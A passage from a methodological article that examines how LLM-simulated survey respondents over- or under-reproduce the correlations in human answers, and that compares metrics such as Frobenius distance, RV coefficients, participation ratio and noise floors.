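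The simulated answers also predicted individuals poorly. They correlated with the matched person's real answers at 0.28 for Gemini and 0.26 for GPT-5-mini, while the regression fitted to human answers reached 0.44 using the same facts. The simulated answers correlated more strongly with the regression's predictions, at 0.59 and 0.55. They followed the typical answer for a persona more closely than real people do, and reflected little of how a particular person differs from it.

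### Reliance on a few persona cues

Suchecki and Florès divided the explained variance among the facts to find out which ones mattered. The value ratings accounted for 37% of it in humans, 53% in Gemini and 70% in GPT-5-mini. The models' answers often depended most on the value closest in meaning to the question. For example, on whether the government should reduce income differences, the rating of equal treatment accounted for 67% of the explained variance in GPT-5-mini's answers but 14% in the humans'. Country was the best predictor of the humans' answers, at 36%.

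The models' answers did not depend on fewer facts per question than the human answers did. The three most important facts accounted for 60% of the explained variance in the human answers, 54% in Gemini's and 58% in GPT-5-mini's. The values stand out for their total weight and for how often the same ones recur. "Understanding different people" is among GPT-5-mini's three most important facts for eight of the 15 questions, including those on income differences, worry about climate change and immigration. Equal treatment is among the top three for six questions, and helping others for five.

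When a model uses the same cue to answer many questions, its answers correlate. Suppose one value rating explains 10% of the variance in each of two human answers, in the same direction, and nothing else connects them. Their correlation will be 0.10. If a model gives that rating enough weight to explain 40% of the variance in each answer, the correlation will be 0.40. Two answers can also correlate through different cues if the cues themselves are correlated. Conformity and tradition are neighbours in Schwartz's circle of values, so their ratings tend to correlate, and a model that relies heavily on both will carry that correlation into its answers.

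Suchecki and Florès tested whether GPT-5-mini's answers depended on these cues by withholding the three most important facts for each question from 1,000 personas. They either deleted the facts or marked them "not recorded". The variance explained by the persona, in units of human variance, fell by about half, from 0.43 to 0.23 with deletion and to 0.22 with marking. The similar results suggest that losing the information mattered much more than shortening the prompt.

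The model relied more on the remaining facts, which recovered 14–19% of what it had lost. Its answers became less varied, with the share choosing the most common answer rising from 45% to 55%. In an earlier run that removed only the most important fact, the second most important took its place on 13 of the 15 questions.

The effect varied a lot by question. Only about a tenth of the explained variance remained for loyalty to leaders and life satisfaction. It increased for three other questions, and for the two about immigration, openness to new experiences became the leading cue. The experiment shows that the answers depend on the cues. We can infer fairly directly that this dependence also makes the answers correlate, since they came from separate calls and had no other way to become correlated.

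Other evidence suggests that models don't exaggerate the effect of every fact about a person. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, changed one detail at a time in the personas of 100 Lithuanian employees and gave the altered personas to 37 models. Switching a persona between a managerial and a non-managerial job moved the simulated scores by an average of 0.49 human standard deviations, close to the real difference of 0.46 between the two groups. Changing education moved them by 0.33, compared with 0.44 among humans, though the human figure rests on only 15 people with secondary education. These personas contained no value ratings, so models may rely most heavily on a persona detail when it closely resembles the question.

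But effects of a realistic size can still produce over-correlation if the rest of the variation is too small. Suppose the persona contributes 0.19 to the variance of each answer, as in humans, but the remaining variance is 0.15, roughly GPT-5-mini's figure, instead of the human 0.81. The persona would then explain 56% of the variance, and separate questions in the earlier example would give a correlation of 0.50 instead of 0.27.

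### One question at a time or one session

If the model can see its earlier answers, the residual covariance is no longer zero. An unusually trusting answer to the first question, even one that arose by chance, becomes part of the prompt for the second. This can restore some of the covariance that is lost when each question is asked separately.

In *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions*, Huang, Li and Shao (2026) trained small models on real survey answers and compared a version that answered each question independently with one that saw the person's previous answers. For the European Social Survey's questions on values, the personas included only country, gender, age band, education and type of place, far less than Suchecki and Florès's personas did.

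The comparison used Cronbach's alpha, a statistic with a maximum of 1 that rises as answers to questions about the same trait become more correlated. When one of the models answered each question independently, on values it had not seen in training, its alpha differed from the human alpha by 0.36 on average. When the model was shown earlier answers, the difference fell to 0.08. The alphas of two samples of real people differed by 0.007.

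In an international survey of teachers' confidence in their own teaching, the error in alpha ranged from 0.64 to 0.83 with independent answers, and from 0.08 to 0.12 with earlier answers shown. Huang and colleagues report only the size of these errors, but their direction is fairly clear. An error of 0.83 means that either the human or the simulated alpha was at most 0.17. A value that low is implausible for people answering a standard set of questions about one trait, so the independent simulated answers must have been almost uncorrelated.

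Despite this improvement, the version that was given earlier answers matched the marginal distributions less well in 11 of 12 comparisons. It had also been trained on linked answers, so showing earlier answers to a model without that training might not work as well.

Without such training, asking all the questions in one session can make the correlations between answers too strong. Robinson (2026), in *Shared Autoregressive Context Can Distort Relationships in Synthetic Data*, had two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Llama-3.3-70B, answer 19 European Social Survey questions at once for each of 2,000 people. The prompt gave ten background facts about the person and three examples of other people with their real answers. After differences between countries were removed, the average size of a correlation was 0.36 for both models, compared with 0.19 among humans.

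Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found a related problem when they asked a model 68 questions about work in a single call. In the simulated data, 67% of the pairs of question groups meant to measure different things were not distinct enough from each other, compared with 33% in the human data. They suggest that the model may reduce a detailed persona to a general character such as "hardworking" and answer everything accordingly, or that it may settle on a point of the answer scale early and keep returning to it.

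Splitting the questionnaire might reduce both effects, but Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė calculated this check only for the single-call version. When they split the questions into three or twelve calls for a smaller group of personas, the average scores changed, generally more with twelve calls than with three. Splitting a questionnaire to correct the correlations may therefore also change the marginal distributions.

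Direct comparisons of asking questions together and asking them separately have produced conflicting results. Robinson notes that *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026), a study of Singaporean public opinion, found advantages in asking one person's questions together, while Choi and colleagues found that separate prompts better reproduced the relationships between answers. These results could both be right, because asking questions in one session adds covariance, which helps if the persona has supplied too little and hurts if it has already supplied too much. Testing this explanation would require varying the persona and the number of questions per call in the same experiment.

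Asking all the questions in one session resembles a human survey more closely than asking them in separate sessions, since respondents also remember their earlier answers. That is a reason to include the single-session format in a test, but it doesn't guarantee human-like correlations.

### Other people's answers in the same prompt

Some researchers save time and money by asking a model to produce many respondents at once. Robinson cites applied studies that requested 30 to 50 in one completion. Each simulated person's answers then become context for the next person's. Robinson tested this by generating the same 2,000 people one at a time and in groups of ten, with the same facts, examples and questions.

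Grouping raised the average size of a correlation from 0.36 to 0.46 for Qwen and to 0.60 for Llama, so both moved further from the human 0.19. Pairs of questions with relatively strong human correlations still tended to have strong simulated ones. The grouped answers had better marginal distributions, so a tester who checked only those might have preferred grouping despite its less accurate correlations.

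A second experiment showed that earlier answers can strongly influence later ones. Robinson gave the models ten identical personas with answers already filled in for nine of them, and asked for the tenth person's answers. In the first version, the nine people who trusted parliament more also trusted the courts more. In the second, Robinson paired the same answers the opposite way, which left the marginal distributions unchanged. For Qwen, the correlation between the tenth person's two answers across many runs was 0.99 in the first version and −0.65 in the second. For Llama, it was 0.73 in the first and 0.04 in the second.

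Because the personas were identical, persona averages could not have contributed to these correlations. The correlations came entirely from residual covariance, which the other answers in the prompt created. Even one preceding person's answers had an effect. With Qwen and a US health survey, hiding them reduced the average error in the correlations from 0.32 to 0.21. Hiding nine people's answers reduced it from 0.37 to 0.20. The marginal distributions got worse in both cases.

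Anyone testing simulated annotators should therefore generate each person in a separate request, though that request can include all the questions. If a product already generates people in groups, the test should use the same group size, since results from people generated one at a time won't apply to groups.

### How much to put in the persona

The human correlation between two answers doesn't depend on what a tester writes in the persona. Adding a relevant fact to the persona usually moves some of the covariance from the residual part to the persona averages. A simulator with accurate averages would therefore get closer to the human correlation of 0.27 as facts were added, even if the questions were asked separately. If a model overweights these facts, adding more may push its correlation well above 0.27.

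A short demographic persona may have almost no effect. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues, 2026) compared personas of eight demographic facts with no persona, using two small models and 31 questions from the US part of the World Values Survey. The personas did not clearly improve overall agreement with the human answers, and agreement on most questions hardly changed. The study did not measure correlations, but if a persona barely affects the answers and the tester asks each question separately, as in this study, the answers will be close to uncorrelated.

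The choice of facts may matter as much as their number. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends choosing facts that correlate with the answers of interest in human data. It also reports what it calls a first indication that models link facts to opinions in ways that resemble how people do. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026) studied attitudes to retirement. Simulated people given some of a real person's survey answers varied more than those given only demographics on all four scales tested. Only those given survey answers reproduced effects that depended on a combination of three variables.

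More detail about a person doesn't reliably make the simulation more accurate, though. Suchecki and Florès describe an earlier analysis by Florès in which simulated people were built from up to 500 of a real person's own answers. These simulations had an accuracy of 0.757, compared with 0.765 for those using demographics alone, and a few background facts still predicted the simulated answers better than the real ones. The form of the information may matter, since another project they cite found that personas based on two-hour interviews predicted people's survey answers better than demographic personas did. But according to *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, work from 2024 found that personas with backstories still left errors in the correlation matrix.

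### Temperature and reasoning

Raising the temperature makes a model's choice of words more random. If each question is asked in a separate call, the extra randomness in one answer is independent of the randomness in the others. As long as each persona's average answers stay the same, this increases the variance but not the covariance, so the correlation falls. For GPT-5-mini, which ran at its fixed temperature of 1, randomness between runs made up 17.5% of the variance. Without it, the model's typical correlation would have been about 0.44 instead of 0.36. Like AlpacaFarm's random label flips, this noise can lower a simulated correlation to the human value without adding the missing residual covariance.

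In a single session, randomness can instead create correlations, because later answers can agree with an earlier one that arose by chance. Robinson found that generating people in groups of ten increased the errors in the correlations at temperatures of both 1 and 0.5. At 1.5, the increase remained for Llama, but Qwen produced too many invalid answers to tell. Some developers no longer let users choose the temperature. GPT-5-mini doesn't allow it, and Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė had to run Claude Opus 4.7 at its default.

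There is less evidence on reasoning, where a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė compared minimal and high reasoning effort in six models, using an overall score for similarity to the human data that included correlations. More reasoning raised the score for three models and lowered it for the other three. Because the score combines correlations with other measures, it can't show how reasoning affected the correlations. Reasoning could plausibly weaken them by helping a model notice that the persona has little bearing on the question. It could also strengthen them, even with separate questions, by leading the model to settle on a worldview for the persona and derive each answer from it.

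## Comparing human and simulated correlation matrices

A tester starts with two tables of answers, one human and one simulated, each with a row for every annotator and a column for every question. The tester converts the answers to numbers, chooses a type of correlation, computes a correlation matrix from each table and measures how far apart the matrices are. The last step is the hardest because simulated correlations can have the wrong strength, the wrong pattern or too few independent directions of disagreement, and no common metric detects all three errors.

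### Turning answers into numbers

Most survey answers have a natural order, such as from 1 for "strongly disagree" to 5 for "strongly agree". "Don't know" has no place on that scale, so the tester should treat it as missing. The numbers must also run in the same direction in the human and simulated tables. Many questionnaires contain reverse-keyed items, which express the opposite attitude from the rest, and researchers flip the answers to these before analysis.

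In *Probable but Not Valid*, a follow-up to their audit of 37 models, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) report that the audit's first version flipped the human answers to 13 reverse-keyed items but not the models' answers. This mistake reverses the sign of every simulated correlation between one of those 13 items and one of the other 55, which affects 715 of the 2,278 pairs. Correcting it changed the ranking of the models but not the audit's main conclusion.

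If every simulated annotator gives the same answer to a question, that question's correlations are undefined. This happened with 13 of the 68 questions for each of two related models in the follow-up. Leaving these questions out makes the simulator look better, because it failed to produce any variation on them. A tester who leaves them out should report how many.

### Pearson or polychoric correlations

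The Pearson correlation is the usual kind. It divides the covariance of two answers by their standard deviations:

$$r_{ij} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(x_i, x_j)}{\sigma_i\,\sigma_j}$$

The Pearson correlation treats the answer codes as evenly spaced numbers, and for two yes/no questions it equals the $\varphi$ defined earlier. Its size depends partly on the marginal distributions, which makes human and simulated correlations harder to compare when those distributions differ.

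The polychoric correlation is designed to remove that dependence. It assumes that each answer reflects a continuous, normally distributed opinion, which the respondent sorts into one of the available categories, and it estimates the correlation between these hidden opinions. If the hidden opinions behind two yes/no questions correlate at 0.5, the Pearson correlation between the answers will be 0.33 when both questions split 50/50, but 0.25 when both split 90/10. The polychoric correlation would be 0.5 in both cases. A simulator that had the right underlying relationship but gave overly lopsided answers would therefore appear to under-correlate if measured by Pearson correlation.

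Polychoric correlations are usually further from zero than Pearson ones. In the first section's example, switching from Pearson to polychoric raises the human correlation from 0.2 to 0.31 and the simulated one from 0.8 to 0.95. Barrie and Cerina used polychoric correlations for their 52 General Social Survey questions.

The normality assumption may be wrong, for example if opinion on a moral question has two peaks. The estimates are also unstable when almost nobody gives some combination of answers, which is often the case in simulated data. If no simulated person answers yes to one of two yes/no questions and no to the other, the estimate goes to 1, regardless of how the underlying opinions are related. Estimating each pair separately can also produce an impossible matrix, as pairwise deletion can. A sensible precaution is to compute both kinds of correlation for both tables and check whether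 the conclusion changes.

### Strength

Take two questions about immigration and one about the minimum wage, with these invented correlations.

| Pair | Humans | Simulated annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Immigration 1 and immigration 2 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Immigration 1 and minimum wage | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Immigration 2 and minimum wage | 0.1 | 0.5 |

A correlation matrix lists each correlation twice and has ones along its diagonal, because every question correlates perfectly with itself. These three pairs therefore contain all the information in each matrix.

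The simplest measure of strength is the average absolute correlation, which is 0.23 for the humans and 0.57 for the simulated annotators. The simulated correlation within the immigration topic is 1.4 times as strong as in the human data, and the correlations across topics are on average five times as strong. This simulator therefore overstates the links between unrelated issues far more than those between related ones. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* reports within-topic and cross-topic averages separately for this reason.

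The Frobenius distance combines the errors on all pairs. If $h_{ij}$ and $s_{ij}$ are the human and simulated correlations between questions $i$ and $j$, it is

$$d_F = \sqrt{\sum_{i<j}(s_{ij}-h_{ij})^2}$$

Here the errors are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, so the distance is 0.60. Some researchers sum over the whole matrix, which counts each pair twice and makes the distance about 1.4 times as large. The distance also grows with the number of questions, and the same typical error per pair would give 4.8 for twenty questions. Distances from questionnaires of different lengths therefore aren't comparable unless the tester divides by the square root of the number of pairs.

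A sampler that answers every question independently has correlations of zero, yet its Frobenius distance is 0.52, which is better than the simulator's 0.60. Most human correlations are weak, so predicting no correlation scores well on this metric. *Latent-Predisposition Personas* points out that making an over-correlated simulator answer more randomly, by any means, will lower its distance. The paper's main comparison therefore holds constant how consistently each simulated person answers, which is one of the respondent-level measures discussed in the next section.

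### Pattern

The pattern correlation is the Pearson correlation between the two lists of off-diagonal entries, here (0.5, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.7, 0.5, 0.5). It is exactly 1 because the pair with the strongest correlation among humans is also strongest in the simulation, and the other two correlations are equal to each other in both lists. Adding the same amount to every simulated correlation, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, does not change it. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė use this measure in their overall score, but report the strength of the correlations separately because the measure "does not penalise a uniform rise of all correlations".

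The usual significance test for a correlation doesn't apply here, because it assumes independent data points and each question appears in many pairs. The Mantel test instead repeatedly shuffles the question labels in one matrix, moving its rows and columns together, and recomputes the pattern correlation each time. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a correlation at least as high as the original. Three questions have only six possible orders, and two of them keep the immigration pair in place, so the p-value in the example is one third even though the pattern correlation is perfect. With dozens of questions the test has plenty of power, but a low p-value shows only that the patterns resemble each other more than expected by chance.

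The pattern correlation also depends on whether a high score on each question means agreement or disagreement. Suppose the human correlations for three questions are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2, and the simulated ones are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3. The pattern correlation is −1. If we reverse the scoring of the third question in both tables, the correlations become 0.3, −0.2, −0.2 and 0.2, −0.3, −0.3, and the pattern correlation is 1, even though neither the people nor the simulator has changed. Political questions often have no natural direction, so a tester should choose the coding before seeing any results.

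Lin's concordance coefficient measures pattern and strength together. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) uses it to compare the correlations between predictors and an outcome in human and simulated data, and it works for a list of off-diagonal entries too:

$$\rho_c = \frac{2\operatorname{Cov}(h,s)}{\operatorname{Var}(h)+\operatorname{Var}(s)+(\bar h-\bar s)^2}$$

This measure reaches 1 only if every simulated correlation equals the corresponding human one. In the immigration example it is 0.23 for the simulator and 0 for the sampler with no correlations, which reverses the ranking by Frobenius distance. It also changes if the tester recodes a question.

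The RV coefficient avoids the coding problem. For two correlation matrices $H$ and $S$ it is

$$\mathrm{RV} = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(HS)}{\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}(H^2)\,\operatorname{tr}(S^2)}}$$

where $\operatorname{tr}$ adds up the diagonal of a matrix. In effect, this multiplies the matrices entry by entry, adds up the products and scales the total so that identical matrices score 1. But the products include the ones on the diagonal, which are the same in every correlation matrix. The simulator scores 0.93 and the sampler with no correlations scores 0.92, so the coefficient barely distinguishes them.

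A modified version leaves out the diagonal:

$$\mathrm{RV}_{m} = \frac{\sum_{i<j} h_{ij}s_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i<j} h_{ij}^2\;\sum_{i<j} s_{ij}^2}}$$

This gives the simulator 0.87. Unlike the pattern correlation, it falls when the simulator adds a constant to every correlation, but doubling them all still has no effect. It also shows what the Frobenius distance is made of. If $\lVert H\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of squared human correlations (the Frobenius norm), and $\lVert S\rVert$ is the same for the simulated ones, then

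$$d_F^2 = \lVert S\rVert^2 + \lVert H\rVert^2 - 2\,\lVert S\rVert\,\lVert H\rVert\,\mathrm{RV}_{m}$$

The norms measure strength and $\mathrm{RV}_m$ measures pattern, so a tester who knows the distance and both norms can tell whether a large distance comes mainly from a difference in strength or in pattern.

### Dimensionality

Dimensionality describes how many separate disagreements a population has. Principal component analysis finds uncorrelated weighted combinations of the answers, called components. The first component varies most across people, and in political surveys it often resembles a left–right scale. The variance of each component is an eigenvalue $\lambda$ of the correlation matrix, and for $k$ questions the eigenvalues add up to $k$.

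In the example, the human eigenvalues are 1.54, 0.96 and 0.50, and the simulated ones are 2.14, 0.56 and 0.30. The first-component share, which is the largest eigenvalue divided by $k$, is 51% for the humans and 71% for the simulated annotators, so a single scale summarises the simulated judgments much better than the human ones.

The participation ratio uses all the eigenvalues:

$$d_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2} = \frac{k^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

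It runs from 1, if all the questions are perfectly correlated, to $k$, if none are correlated. *The Evaluation Blind Spot* (2026) uses it to count how many distinct abilities a collection of AI benchmarks measures. Here it is 2.54 for the humans and 1.81 for the simulated annotators.

For a correlation matrix, the sum of squared eigenvalues depends only on the correlations' sizes, so the formula can also be written as

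$$d_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\,r_{\text{rms}}^2}$$

where $r_{\text{rms}}$ is the root-mean-square correlation. That is how the 9.7 effective dimensions of the human respondents in *Answering the persona, not the person* convert to a typical correlation of 0.20. It also means the participation ratio adds nothing to a measure of average strength. Imagine four questions that form two separate pairs, with a correlation of 0.6 within each pair and none between them. Then imagine four questions that all correlate with each other at 0.35. The participation ratio is about 2.9 in both cases, although the first population has two separate disagreements and the second has one general one. The first-component share does differ, at 40% and 51%.

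Barrie and Cerina measured constraint with the first-component share and with effective dependence, which is based on the determinant of the correlation matrix. The determinant, which is the product of the eigenvalues, equals 1 when no questions are correlated and 0 when at least one question can be predicted perfectly from the others. In the immigration example, the determinant is 0.74 for the humans and 0.36 for the simulated annotators.

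None of these numbers shows whether the human and simulated components are about the same thing. A simulated population could have the right first-component share with a first component about religion instead of economics. Tucker's congruence coefficient compares the loadings, meaning the weights that connect a component or factor to each question. If these are $x_i$ for the humans and $y_i$ for the simulated annotators, it is

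$$\phi = \frac{\sum_i x_i y_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i x_i^2\,\sum_i y_i^2}}$$

By convention, a congruence of 0.85 counts as fair similarity and values above 0.95 as practically identical. In the example, the first components have a congruence of 0.96, even though the minimum-wage question's weight relative to the immigration questions is 0.37 among the humans and 0.88 in the simulation. Congruence is high whenever most loadings have the same sign, which is common when all the questions are keyed in the same direction. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė therefore shuffled the items to estimate the congruence expected by chance. On a 17-item scale of work engagement, 10 of their 37 models did no better than this chance value.

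Barrie and Cerina instead projected the simulated answers onto the human components to measure how much of the simulated variation runs along each human line of disagreement. In the example, the three human components account for 51%, 32% and 17% of the human variance but 67%, 23% and 10% of the simulated variance, so the simulator exaggerates the main human disagreement and understates the others.

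| Metric | Perfect match | Simulator | No correlations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frobenius distance | 0 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Pattern correlation | 1 | 1 | undefined |
| Concordance | 1 | 0.23 | 0 |
| RV coefficient | 1 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Modified RV coefficient | 1 | 0.87 | undefined |
| Tucker's congruence, first component | 1 | 0.96 | undefined |
| First-component share | 51% | 71% | 33% |
| Participation ratio | 2.54 | 1.81 | 3 |
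| Determinant | 0.74 | 0.36 | 1 |

This simulator can score as perfect, poor or worse than a simulator with no correlations, depending on the metric. A test needs at least one measure of the correlations' strength, one of their pattern and one of their dimensionality, all chosen in advance.

Real models differ in the same ways. In *Probable but Not Valid*, 47 text-generating models had a median pattern correlation of 0.73 with the human data, but their median average correlation was 0.36, compared with 0.22 among the humans. The paper also tested 14 decision models, a recent type that returns a probability for each point on the answer scale instead of text. Their median average correlation was 0.28, closer to the human value, but their patterns mostly matched the human data less well. Which type ranks higher therefore depends on whether the models are ranked by strength or by pattern.

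### Covariance can be too low when correlation is too high

A correlation matrix contains no information about how much people's answers vary. The covariance of two answers does:

$$\operatorname{Cov}(x_i,x_j) = r_{ij}\,\sigma_i\,\sigma_j$$

Simulated annotators often use a narrower part of the answer scale than people do, so their answers can be too strongly correlated and still have too little covariance. For example, if a simulator doubles a correlation from 0.2 to 0.4 but halves both standard deviations from 1 to 0.5, the covariance falls from 0.2 to 0.1.

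*Probable but Not Valid* reports an average correlation of 0.41 for the decision model Jev 1.13, nearly twice the human 0.22, but its typical item had only 46% of the human standard deviation. That puts its covariances at roughly 40% of the human level. OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini almost matched the human average correlation, at 0.23, but had only 28% of the human standard deviation, so its covariances were about a twelfth of the human level. A tester who looked only at its average correlation would have missed this.

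Errors in the standard deviations and the correlations can also cancel. In the immigration example, suppose the human answers to each question have a standard deviation of 1 and the simulated answers have a standard deviation of 0.5. The human covariances are then 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1, and the simulated ones are 0.175, 0.125 and 0.125. For the two pairs that involve the minimum wage, the simulated covariance is nearly right even though the simulated correlation is five times the human one.

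Which error matters more depends on how someone will use the data. A researcher who predicts one answer from another by regression would find that a one-point difference on immigration goes with a 0.5-point difference on the minimum wage, when the human figure is 0.1. A researcher who adds the three answers into a single score would get a standard deviation of 1.26 instead of 2.10, and might conclude that the population is less divided than it is. Reporting the ratio of standard deviations alongside the correlation metrics shows both errors. This is especially important with polychoric correlations, which fix the spread of every hidden opinion at 1.

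A simulator might place two parties too far apart and make the members of each party too alike, yet still get the right standard deviation for the whole population because the two errors offset each other. *Latent-Predisposition Personas* therefore reports the gap between parties and the spread within them separately.

### A close match on averages with a distant structure

*On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) tests whether models that match people's average answers also match the correlations between those answers. Libovický turned World Values Survey questions into 143 prompts in English, German and Czech, and gave them to four open models (versions of LLaMA 3, Mistral, EuroLLM and Qwen 2.5). Each model answered the whole questionnaire in one conversation, either with numbers alone or with a written justification before each number. He compared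 the models' answers with those of survey respondents from the United States, the United Kingdom, Czechia, Germany, Iran and China.

Libovický ran the conversation many times with random sampling and no personas, and treated each run as one respondent. For each country and each version of a model, he computed a matrix of Pearson correlations between every pair of questions. His self-correlation distance is the Frobenius distance between two of these matrices. An unscaled distance for 143 questions would be much larger than the values he reports, but he does not explain how he scaled them, so they are comparable only within his paper.

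Mistral with written justifications, in English, came closest to the average American answers. With all answers scaled from 0 to 1, the mean squared difference was 0.022, about the same as between some pairs of Western countries. But its self-correlation distance from the United States was 1.62, while the distances between the six countries ranged from 0.64 to 0.95. By this metric, the correlations among Iranian or Chinese people's answers were closer to the American ones than Mistral's were.

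The norms help to explain why. Mistral's was 2.80 and that of the United States was 1.66. The distance between two matrices is at least the difference between their norms, so Mistral's distance had to be at least 1.14, which is more than the distance between any two countries. LLaMA 3 with written justifications had a norm of 1.70, close to the American one, but its distance was still 1.29, so its error was mostly in the pattern of correlations. Assuming that Libovický scaled norms and distances in the same way and left out the diagonal, the formula above gives a modified RV coefficient with the United States of about 0.86 for Mistral and 0.71 for LLaMA 3, compared with 0.84 to 0.92 for the other five countries. On that assumption, Mistral's pattern was about as similar to the American one as the other countries' patterns were, but its correlations were much too strong.

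On the same assumption, a sampler with no correlations would have a distance equal to the American norm, 1.66. Mistral is only slightly better, at 1.62, and EuroLLM with written justifications (1.74) and Qwen with bare numbers (2.13) are worse.

These results are weak evidence of how well current models simulate particular people. The four models have only 7 to 9 billion parameters and date from 2023 and 2024. The runs also differed only by chance, whereas the human respondents differed in age, religion, income and many other ways. Any correlation between a model's answers therefore came from the conversation.

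Versions that matched the human averages more closely tended to have worse structure, but this did not hold within every model. Across all models, languages and countries, the mean squared difference and the self-correlation distance correlated at −0.39. Within single models, the correlation was −0.66 for Mistral and −0.37 for LLaMA 3, but it was positive for Qwen (0.12) and EuroLLM (0.28).

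## Allowing for noise and checking against simple statistical baselines

Libovický judged his models' errors against the distances between countries. Those distances include sampling error as well as real differences, because he estimated each country's correlations from a single sample of its people. The human noise floor is the difference a metric shows between two samples of real people from the same population. Even a perfect simulator would show this difference, so a distance means little until the tester knows the floor.

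### Setting the noise floor

A comparison of two samples contains the sampling errors of both, each about $1/\sqrt{n}$ for a weak correlation, and their squares add up. If most correlations are weak, the squared Frobenius distance averages about

$$d_F^2 \approx d_{\text{true}}^2 + m\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)$$

where $d_{\text{true}}$ is the distance between the two populations, $m$ is the number of pairs of questions, and $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the sample sizes.

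The workplace survey used by Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė has 263 respondents and 68 questions, which make 2,278 pairs. Two samples of 263 people from a population with no correlations would differ by about 0.087 per pair, which gives a Frobenius distance of 4.2. With 100 people in each sample, the difference would be 0.14 per pair and the distance 6.7. A simulator that raised every correlation by 0.14 would also have a distance of 6.7, before any sampling error. The median model in their October follow-up raised correlations by about that much, so with samples of 100, sampling error alone would produce a distance as large as the one the tester is trying to detect.

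The average correlation is much steadier because errors on different pairs partly cancel. In the follow-up, the human average of 0.22 rose only to 0.25 in a subset of 100 people, still well below the median model's 0.36.

The formula is approximate, and many metrics have no such formula. A more general method is to split the human sample randomly into halves, compute the metric between them, and repeat this perhaps 50 times to get an average and a range. This makes the floor too high because the halves are smaller than the full sample. Halves of the 263 would differ by about 5.9 instead of 4.2. If there are enough people, it is better to draw two human samples as large as those in the actual comparison.

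Sample size also biases some metrics in one direction. Sampling errors don't cancel once they are squared, so they make any population's disagreements look less varied than they are. If 100 people answer 68 unrelated questions, their answers will appear to have about 41 effective dimensions, compared with about 64 for 1,000 people. A tester who compared 1,000 simulated annotators with 100 real people could therefore miss over-correlation in the simulated annotators' answers. Using equal numbers of each avoids this.

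### Error in the human answers

Random error weakens the correlations between people's answers, so a simulated annotator with exactly the right opinions would look over-correlated if it reported them with less error than people do. This is a serious objection to reports of over-correlation.

The attenuation formula gives the size of the effect:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\,\sqrt{\rho_1\,\rho_2}$$

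Here $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ are the test-retest reliabilities of the two questions, the correlations between the same respondents' answers at two different times. A true correlation of 0.4 appears as 0.28 if both reliabilities are 0.7, and as 0.38 if both are 0.95. A population that answers more consistently would therefore seem to have a correlation more than a third stronger, even though the true correlation is the same.

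For the August audit, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė sent 30 personas to each of 31 models 20 times. They measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between people rather than between one person's repeated answers. The median across models was 0.87, with a range of 0.52 to 0.93. A published figure for human respondents is 0.78, so most of the models were more consistent than people.

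Correcting the average correlations in the follow-up with these figures raises the human one from 0.22 to 0.28 and the simulated one from 0.36 to 0.41, so the gap only falls from 0.14 to 0.13. The simulated correction may be too large because the formula assumes that errors on different questions are unrelated. When a model answers all 68 questions in one call, a chance deviation in one answer can carry over to the next. Correcting only the human correlation leaves a gap of 0.08.

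Both reliabilities are for scores averaged over several questions, and single answers are less reliable. Measurement error could explain the whole gap if a single human answer had a reliability between 0.53 and 0.61, depending on whether we also correct for error in the simulated answers. This is plausible because Jenke and King's rate of changed answers corresponds to a reliability of about 0.54 on an evenly split question. The average correlation therefore can't show whether the gap reflects anything beyond measurement error.

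The pattern of correlations is more informative. If all questions are about equally unreliable, error shrinks every correlation by the same factor. Correcting for enough error to raise the human average from 0.22 to 0.36 would multiply every correlation by about 1.6. Within a questionnaire, human correlations were 0.16 higher between questions on the same subtopic than between questions on different subtopics, so the correction should increase that difference to 0.26. In the median model, the difference was 0.17. The models' correlations seem to exceed the human ones by a similar amount whether or not the questions are closely related, and random error in the human answers would not produce that pattern.

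A second result from the audit is consistent with this. To check whether question groups are distinct, the audit divides the correlations between groups by the correlations within them, so error that affects all questions equally cancels out. The simulated data still failed this check twice as often as the human data.

A tester can apply the same reasoning without repeating any questions. In the invented example about immigration and the minimum wage, the human correlations were 0.5 within immigration and 0.1 across topics, while the simulated ones were 0.7 and 0.5. Error could explain the first difference if the immigration questions had a reliability of 0.71. For error to explain the second as well, the minimum-wage question would need a reliability of about 0.06, meaning that people answered it almost at random.

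If human reliability is known, the tester can also make the simulated answers as unreliable as the human ones. For example, replacing a random 5% of the simulated answers to each question with other simulated people's answers to that question would lower a reliability of 0.87 to 0.78 and an average correlation of 0.36 to 0.32. The marginal distributions would stay the same on average. The method works with any metric, because the tester can recompute it on the altered data.

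The right comparison depends on the purpose. A researcher who replaces a survey with simulated answers needs them to behave like survey answers, errors included, and so should use the uncorrected gap. Someone studying how people's values are related should correct both the human and the simulated correlations for noise. This correction is especially important for personas built to raise reliability, because steadier answers will correlate more strongly even if the underlying opinions are unchanged.

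Correcting for reliability doesn't remove every distortion. Some people tend to agree with statements regardless of their content. Because they do so each time they take the survey, the habit counts as reliable, and it strengthens the correlations between statements worded in the same direction. Test-retest reliability also counts a real change of mind as error.

### Three baselines

The noise floor limits how well even a perfect simulator could score. Comparing a simulator's score with those of simple statistical baselines shows how much of it requires a language model.

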